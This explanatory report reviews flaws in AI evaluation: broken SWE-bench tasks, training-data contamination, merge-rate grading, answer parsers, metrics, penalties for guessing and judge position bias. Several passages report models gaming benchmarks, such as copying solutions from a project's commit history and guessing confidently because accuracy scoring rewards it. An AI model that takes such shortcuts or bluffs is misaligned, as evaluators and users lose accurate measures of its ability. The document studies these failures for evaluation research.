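The 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those o3 did not solve consistently. If it did apply, 297 of the 500 tasks would be flawed, including 215 of the 362 that o3 solved consistently. That is unlikely for the kinds of flaw OpenAI found, because o3's repeated passes on those 362 tasks show that their tests accept at least some solutions a model would write.

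The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, even if none of the other 362 is. If 5% of the 362 were flawed, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI chose that range partly because maintainers had merged the fix for every issue in the benchmark. But a merge is evidence that the reference solution is acceptable, and gives little evidence about whether the tests would accept a different one.

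The audit started from failures, so it would have missed most tasks whose tests are too lenient.

If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures would have been on tasks with faulty tests or descriptions.

### Why passing an impossible task is suspicious

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. This many successes suggest that it had information from outside the tasks, although a model might guess one unstated function name from a project's naming habits. In one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which Django introduced in version 4.1 and which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter, placed its introduction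 in "4.1 or 4.2" and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

This example shows that GPT-5.2 had learned about a later version of Django. It could have learned that from public release notes without seeing the benchmark. Either way, its training data contained part of the solution.

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right method and reproduced the new condition in the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced most of a fix from the task's ID alone. Since GPT-5 could have leaked the answers, a model judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the published examples. OpenAI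 doesn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

Contamination makes an overly strict test worse. A model that has memorised the original fix will use the expected function name and pass, while a model that works out its own correct solution may fail. The test then favours the contaminated model, and the gap in scores looks like a difference in programming ability.

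Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the general argument that public data invalidates such benchmarks. He points out that models score close to zero when a benchmark first appears, which suggests they have not memorised the answers. This is good evidence about the first models tested but weaker evidence about later ones, whose developers may have collected training data after the benchmark and discussions of it had spread online. OpenAI's examples also concern recall of particular fixes, which low early scores do not rule out.

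OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

### The same problems in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and less exposed to contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark uses public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. Experts rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, and other checks covered the environment and the tests. The tests came from the projects' histories. Scale Labs describes checking them for relevance and flakiness, meaning different results on identical code. A relevant, stable test can still reject a valid alternative solution.

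The best scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark. An automated filter examined the prompts, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers assessed each task before looking at the automated analysis, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

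| Defect | Example or explanation | Usual scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests demand an implementation detail that the prompt does not specify | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests enforce a requirement that a model could not reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | False rejection |
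| Low-coverage tests | Tests check only part of the requested feature | False acceptance |

In one task, a model has to write table-of-contents entries in a text format. The prompt specifies the format down to the spacing and shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%, about 30 tasks. OpenAI attributes part of the overall difference between the reviews to engineers selecting several labels for a task. Low coverage may also be harder to find from model attempts than overly strict tests are, because it produces no error message and the reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that the tests would accept.

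Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the counts are probably too low if the reviewers judged the flagged tasks correctly. But the engineers knew that a filter had selected these tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

Models can pass some broken tasks. Apart from the low-coverage tasks, the agents counted about 170 broken tasks and the engineers about 180. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have inferred the hidden requirement from nearby code, remembered the original change or found the answer in the project's files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied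 solutions from a project's commit history, a type of shortcut covered in a later section.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In late October 2026, Scale Labs' page on the benchmark still did not mention the audit.

### Datacurve's estimate of both error rates

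The OpenAI audits count flawed tasks, not wrongly graded solutions. An overly strict test may still grade most attempts correctly, for example if most models happen to choose the name the test requires. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated the grading errors instead. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times and had a model judge whether each solution worked.

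| Benchmark | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

With the SWE-Bench Pro rates, a model that truly solves 60% of tasks would record 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085, or 49%, and a model that solved everything would record 76%. The 80.3% in OpenAI's audit exceeds this limit, so the 24% rejection rate for correct solutions cannot hold for every model on the full benchmark. The 30 tasks may have been worse than average, or the best models may produce the expected details more often than other models.

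Datacurve also has an interest in showing that its own benchmark grades more accurately, and any mistakes by the model judge would affect all four figures. But Datacurve chose the tasks at random and judged passes as well as failures, so it could estimate false acceptances, which OpenAI could not do from its audit of Verified.

The choice between the two benchmarks affects the ranking. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so better grading may explain only part of the change.

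### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

Counting the faulty solutions that tests accept requires a standard for what should pass. METR's standard was whether the project's maintainers would merge the change. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes.

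METR made the adjustment by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, the maintainers' approval rate for human-written changes, which it treated as the highest rate anyone could expect. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its change on 24%, the raw gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives 35%, which narrows the gap to 25 points. Across the five models in the study, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The method assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change as a good human-written one.

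Maintainers also gave their main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The first two groups are false acceptances because the tests were supposed to detect those faults. The third group are false acceptances only if the benchmark is meant to measure whether code is ready to merge.

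METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The models' scores by this standard were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't fully explain the gap.

The standard can also affect comparisons between models. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the tests would not measure. It also found that merge rates had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that had been the best available at their release, this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

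These results come from 95 tasks in three projects, and the newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

### Grading by the merge standard

FrontierCode applies the maintainers' standard to every attempt. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, developed the benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. A maintainer divides the grading criteria into blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and lesser points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

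Several of the methods address the faults in pull-request tests. If a solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model edits the tests to fit, and the scorer runs them as usual. This would let a correct solution to the pylint task pass, though the language model could make mistakes in its edits. The scorer runs any agent-written tests against the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files an agent may change and by how much.

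FrontierCode's merge standard can reject code that a functional test would accept. In one task, the agent has to create a single helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly. The user would see identical text, so a test of the output would pass. FrontierCode gives the solution zero because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line of these warnings. Whether this rejection is correct depends on whether the score is meant to describe working code or maintainable code.

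Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds more criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements an agent should infer without being told. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the program, the agent should fix it in both places. These criteria resemble the flaw OpenAI found in the sympy task, where the tests covered problems the description left out. The difference is whether a competent developer could discover the requirement from the code. Reasonable reviewers will sometimes disagree about that, so each unstated requirement needs a written justification.

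The maintainers' merged code was also an unreliable reference. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle edge cases that the merged change had missed, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the October 2026 launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. The newer version has both larger tasks and stricter criteria, so the changes in score and rank can't be attributed to grading alone.

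The accuracy of the grading is also hard for outsiders to check. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives. They keep the tasks private to avoid contamination, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

### Checking a test suite in order

An analyst can check a test suite by running it on solutions already known to be correct or faulty. The easiest check comes first, because if it fails, the later results are hard to interpret.

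1. **Run the reference solution.** Run the tests on the original code, where the tests for the issue should fail, and then on the reference solution, where everything should pass. Repeat both runs in a fresh environment to find unstable tests. *Auditing DeepSWE* points out that if a reference solution fails its own tests, the two contradict each other, but the failure does not show which is at fault. A pass shows only that one solution can get through.
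2. **Try valid alternatives.** Write a correct solution that differs from the reference in its function names, file layout and message wording, or take one from saved model attempts after an engineer has confirmed that it works. If it fails, the tests are too strict. For the pylint task, renaming `get_annotation` would have been enough to expose the fault.
3. **Try incomplete solutions.** FrontierCode's task authors imitate a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with work they know is wrong. An analyst can submit unchanged code, fix only the example in the issue, or remove one required feature at a time from the reference solution. Each version that passes identifies something the tests do not check.
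4. **Compare the tests with the prompt.** For every condition in the tests, find the sentence in the prompt or the code in the project that would lead a developer to it. Conditions with no such source are unstated requirements, like those in the sympy task. Then work in the other direction and look for requests in the prompt that no test covers. An AI auditor such as Auto Benchmark Audit can draft this comparison, but an engineer who knows the project should decide what a developer could infer.

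After repairing a test, the analyst should rerun all the trial solutions, because a test loosened to accept a valid alternative can also accept an incomplete solution.

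## Checking answer parsers, response formats and metrics

Benchmarks that do not run code usually require answers in a set format, and a parser extracts the answer from the model's output. The parser, the format and the metric can each change the score even when the model's ability stays the same, so an analyst should test each one separately.

### Changing one thing at a time

The easiest test is to rescore the saved outputs with a different parser. Since the outputs are the same, any change in the score comes from the parser. Zhang and colleagues did this by having people extract the GSM8K answers by hand. Rescoring the same outputs with another metric, such as one that gives partial credit, shows how much a result depends on the metric.

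The next test is to keep the same questions but ask for the answers in a different form, such as a single letter instead of an explanation that ends with a letter. This requires a new run, and the results are harder to interpret because a model allowed to write only one letter can't write out its reasoning first.

| Keep the same | Change | What a different score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs | Parser | At least one of the parsers misreads some answers |
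| Saved outputs and parser | Metric | The result depends on how the metric gives credit |
| Model and questions | Requested format | The format affects how the model answers or how well the parser reads it |
| Model, questions, format and scorer | Nothing, but run the model again | A setting has changed without anyone noticing, or results vary between runs |

A format effect may apply only to the wording tested. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), single-token answers had a 12.4-point advantage on one measure. On a second wording of the items, the advantage was 2.6 points, with an uncertainty interval from −5.3 to +10.5.

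### A parser that took the last option mentioned

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe six failures in their own measurements. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, then compared them with the original models on Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic. They believed and wrote up four findings that further checks showed to be false.

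Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a scoring artefact caused by an answer parser. Models were instructed to give their answer on a separate line, but the parser ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model answered B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the parser would record D. This penalised wordy models and gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. They report that making the parser look for the requested line first removed the artefact, but they do not give the gap that remained.

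A parser that looks for the answer on a requested line needs a rule for responses that leave the line out. One paper's parser searches the rest of the text in these cases, and the paper reports how often this happens. This fallback rate distinguishes models that answer wrongly from models that ignore the format. One fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Gpt-OSS left out the line in 70% of its responses.

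For the fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen, scores were also calculated from only the responses that included the line. Each logic score is the average of the model's accuracies on the three possible labels.

| Test | Base, all responses | Fine-tuned, all responses | Base, line included | Fine-tuned, line included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Common sense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
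| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

The gap falls from 9.6 points to 0.2 in mathematics, from 6.6 to 4.0 in common sense, and from 5.3 to 3.2 in logic. These comparisons may favour the fine-tuned model, because it may leave out the line more often on questions it is more likely to get wrong. It left out the line on 46% of the logic items, compared with 0.2% for the base model, so the last two columns cover quite different sets of questions. Comparing the models only on items where both included the line would be fairer. Having people extract the missing answers would be better still, because it would keep every item.

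### A deficit that depended on the response format

In one comparison, all 12 fine-tuned versions seemed to have lost some common sense, scoring 3.0 points below the base model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer. They withdrew the finding because the fine-tuned versions now scored 1.7 points above the base model.

A 1.7-point difference on 300 questions is about five answers, which is weak evidence that fine-tuning improved common sense. But the reversal suggests that the deficit appears only when the models reason at length. That deficit may still matter to users who want the reasoning, and in the table above, the Qwen version trailed by 4.0 points even when it followed the format.

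The letter-only format did not suit the logic questions. The base model's score on them fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Those questions take several steps to solve, so a format that does not allow written reasoning probably measures a different ability.

Comparisons between formats or languages also require the same questions. In an early result, the fine-tuned model scored 17.5 points lower when reasoning in Greek than in English, but the English questions were easier overall. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the questions and the answer language the same and varied only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

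### Contaminated items and a biased translation

Two of the failures came from the items, and neither rescoring nor a new format would have revealed them.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found 13-word sequences from the training data in 175 of the 450 logic test items (38.9%), but in none of the mathematics or common sense items. The logic items and some of the training data came from the same public collection, which the researchers had never checked because they assumed it was reserved for testing. Removing the shared items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so the contamination had also distorted comparisons between models. A search for identical wording can still miss paraphrased items.

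The other fault was in the translation of the mathematics questions. To enlarge the test, the researchers had a commercial AI model translate about 1,100 GSM8K problems into Greek. That model came from the same family as those that wrote the Greek reasoning for the training data. As a check, the researchers kept 250 human-translated problems.

| Model | Human translation | Machine translation | Difference |
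|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95.6 | 90.7 | −4.9 |
| Fine-tuned on a subset of the reasoning data | 94.0 | 95.1 | +1.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all the reasoning data | 93.6 | 95.3 | +1.7 |
| Fine-tuned in two phases | 87.6 | 90.4 | +2.8 |

The base model was the best of the four on the human translations but third on the machine translations, and it was the only model whose score fell. The two columns contain different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the change, but harder problems should have lowered every model's score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the fine-tuned models had adapted to the translator's style of Greek. A contamination check would not detect this, because the problems were new to the models.

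### Number separators and a hidden default

In Greek, as in many European languages, 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred and 3,5 means three and a half. The parser in the Greek study deleted commas and treated full stops as decimal points, so it read a correct answer of 114.200 as 114.2 and marked it wrong. It could also mark a wrong answer of 3,5 correct if the reference answer was 35. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the fault when they reread the scorer's code before using it to provide training rewards. It affected only five of 1,100 answers, or 0.45 percentage points.

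A parser cannot always determine whether 1.500 means one and a half or fifteen hundred, because the period may be a decimal point or a thousands separator. Accepting both readings would reduce false rejections but could let wrong answers through. It is safer to specify the number format in the prompt and test the parser on examples of both formats.

The sixth failure was in the settings. When the researchers remeasured the starting model to compare it with a later round of training, it left out the answer line in only 1.1% of responses, compared with 24% in the earlier run. They rescored the old outputs with the current parser and got 24.1%, so the difference must have come from the outputs rather than the scorer. The software turned reasoning off by default, so the model had answered without reasoning while the results went into a file labelled as reasoning.

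The mistake caused no crash, and the numbers looked plausible. The researchers caught it only because they repeated a measurement whose result they already knew. An analyst can make the same check on a small scale before each large run. Even with correct settings, small gaps between single training runs are weak evidence, since changing only the random seed moved one model's score by up to 7.7 points.

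### Steady gains that look like sudden jumps

A metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Exact match, for example, gives credit only if every token is right. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
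| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three points to the exact match score, whereas raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more than 55. Someone who saw only the exact match scores might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

This possibility was central to a debate about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in scores came from the choice of metric. They showed that scores which jumped under accuracy or exact match rose smoothly under measures such as the probability of each token,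 as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that a curve like p¹⁰ looks more abrupt when researchers test models at only a few points along it.

Later work disputes how much this explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still finds discontinuities after the change of metric in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also finds that jumps remain under continuous metrics, and argues that some smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. One example is the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities, where lower is better. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on every option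 gets 0.75, a much better score, although both ignore the question. A smooth improvement in the score can therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident without getting better at the task.

The debate gives analysts a reason to calculate more than one metric from the same outputs before they call a difference between models a jump. Which metric to emphasise depends on the use. A ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, so exact match is the appropriate measure of whether a model can supply one. Accuracy per digit is better for tracking progress among models that rarely get the whole number right.

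### Marking that rewards guessing

Accuracy gives zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages developers to build models that guess, and that it helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

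Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model abstains on those other 40 questions, it scores 60, while a model that guesses averages a score of 68 and 32 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine of them, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

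c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct, so c > t. With t = 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3 points. The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which does not fit its formula. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.5 and a penalty of one point, the guessing model in the earlier example would score 68 − 32 = 36 and the honest one would still score 60.

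Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring method affects how useful a simple safeguard appears. Four models answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The researchers scored the same outputs first by accuracy, then with a one-point penalty for each error.

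| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score without safeguard | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard raises every model's penalised score but lowers its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Subtracting the penalised score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which the safeguard cut from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

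Telling the models about the penalty also changed their answers. GPT-5's penalised score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the marking. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Objections to penalties, and adoption so far

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model may learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still guess in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that the three categories of right, wrong and abstaining are crude. A response such as "probably 1912, but I'm not certain" fits none of them well, and some wrong answers do more harm than others.

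The experiment tested existing models with a safeguard added through prompts. Nobody trained a model under the new rules, so the experiment also does not show that different marking would produce models that hallucinate less. Developers would plausibly respond to the incentive, because they choose between models partly by benchmark scores, but the experiment didn't measure this.

Guessing may also be only one cause of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it with two other explanations. One is a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The other is that training on human ratings contributes to hallucination, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. If either is right, penalties could reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them.

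Few benchmarks appear to have adopted penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2026) mention a recent "net score" that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, but they still find that most popular benchmarks favour guessing. If abstentions are counted separately from wrong answers, an analyst can use saved outputs to calculate the score under any penalty, but not to learn how the models would have answered if they had known about the penalty.

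### Unsolvable puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 involved most of these problems at once. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Two of the puzzles became the focus of the dispute:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
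- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

Each model had to list every move, and a program checked whether the moves were legal and reached the goal. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

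Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the scorer gave every model zero on them, as if the models had made a mistake. Running a search program on each puzzle beforehand would have identified the unsolvable ones, much as running the reference solution exposes a broken coding task.

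In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a boat that held two, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. With a boat that held four, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and not all reasoning models failed with three pairs.

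### Output limits and Tower of Hanoi

Lawsen also blamed output limits for the failures on Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, but the models could write at most 64,000. Puzzles with 13 or more disks were therefore impossible to answer in the required format, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. But most models' accuracy had collapsed before they reached nine disks, which take only about 5,000 tokens.

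Lawsen suggested that models stopped early by choice, and quoted one that did so to avoid making its answer too long. If so, the models failed to follow the format. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came well before the end of the list. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, it came around move 40.

Another explanation is that small errors add up, as they do in the ten-token example. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 steps would be excellent on most benchmarks but would ruin a task with thousands of steps. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time.

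However, a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If its accuracy there was 97%, the same error rate per move would give 78% with eight disks, but the model began to fail badly at that size. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, so the all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated a real decline.

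Two retests also found that accuracy collapsed when output length was not a problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with up to eight disks. Accuracy collapsed even though no output reached the token limit. They then let Claude and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that reported the position of the disks, so the models didn't have to keep track of the puzzle. Accuracy collapsed with fewer disks than before, often because the models got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

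### What the Hanoi failures measured

Lawsen also changed the response format, asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models did very well in a small number of trials. This shows that they could program the standard method. Shojaee and colleagues had put the method in the prompt and found that models still failed at about the same number of disks when they had to write out the moves. The two results are compatible, since a model can program a procedure correctly and still make mistakes when writing out the moves.

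Whether such mistakes count as failures of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Shojaee and colleagues consider carrying out logical steps reliably to be part of reasoning, and compare writing a program to using software in an exam on integration. Lawsen considers listing thousands of moves closer to typing than to reasoning. The retests support the narrower finding that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in one attempt. They do not show that such tasks are impossible for language models, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports a system that completed one without a mistake.

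A more informative response format can help identify why a model failed. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi and requires them to write every disk's position after each move. This separates errors in tracking the puzzle, where the model chooses the right move but writes the wrong position, from errors in choosing a move, where it writes the position correctly but departs from the strategy. The list of moves in the Apple experiment could not distinguish the two.

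## Checking language models used as graders

A parser cannot grade medical advice or a summary, because a good answer can take many forms. Many benchmarks use a model judge for such answers. Besides the errors any scorer can make, a judge may favour an answer because of its position, its length or the model that wrote it.

### Comparing two answers and marking one

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The benchmark then reports how often each model wins. In the other common set-up, the judge reads a single answer and may give it a mark from 1 to 5, compare it with a reference, or decide whether it meets each requirement in a list called a rubric.

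When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. A judge that marks answers individually may give higher marks than people would. Yes-or-no rubrics avoid both problems, but the judge can still misread a requirement or overlook an omission. An answer's length and authorship can affect the verdict whether the judge compares answers or marks them individually.

### Position bias and the swap test

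Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, whatever its quality. Showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, tests for this bias.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 70 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 24, and whichever comes second for 6. Its verdict flips on 30% of the pairs. The answer shown first wins 118 of the 200 comparisons, or 59%, so the position bias is 9 percentage points above an even split. If the 30 flips had been divided equally between the two positions, the flip rate would still be 30% but the position bias would be zero.

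Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judges using MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that people have compared. Position bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason before judging.

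Running a judge repeatedly with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges but was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

The direction of the bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on article summaries and found 329 cases in which its preference depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 273 of them and whichever came first in 27. An average can also hide large effects on single questions. GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant bias overall in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but the order significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of the 29 questions.

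Pairs of answers that differ but are close in quality test a judge for position bias better than identical pairs, because a judge can recognise identical answers and declare a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges identical pairs and found a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but one of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 12.5 points in the MT-Bench test. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest on pairs that are close in quality.

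A common remedy is to record a tie whenever the two orders produce different winners. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered the accuracy of all five judges on LLMBar, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3%. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so a tie is always wrong and loses the cases where a single order would have given the right verdict.

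### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

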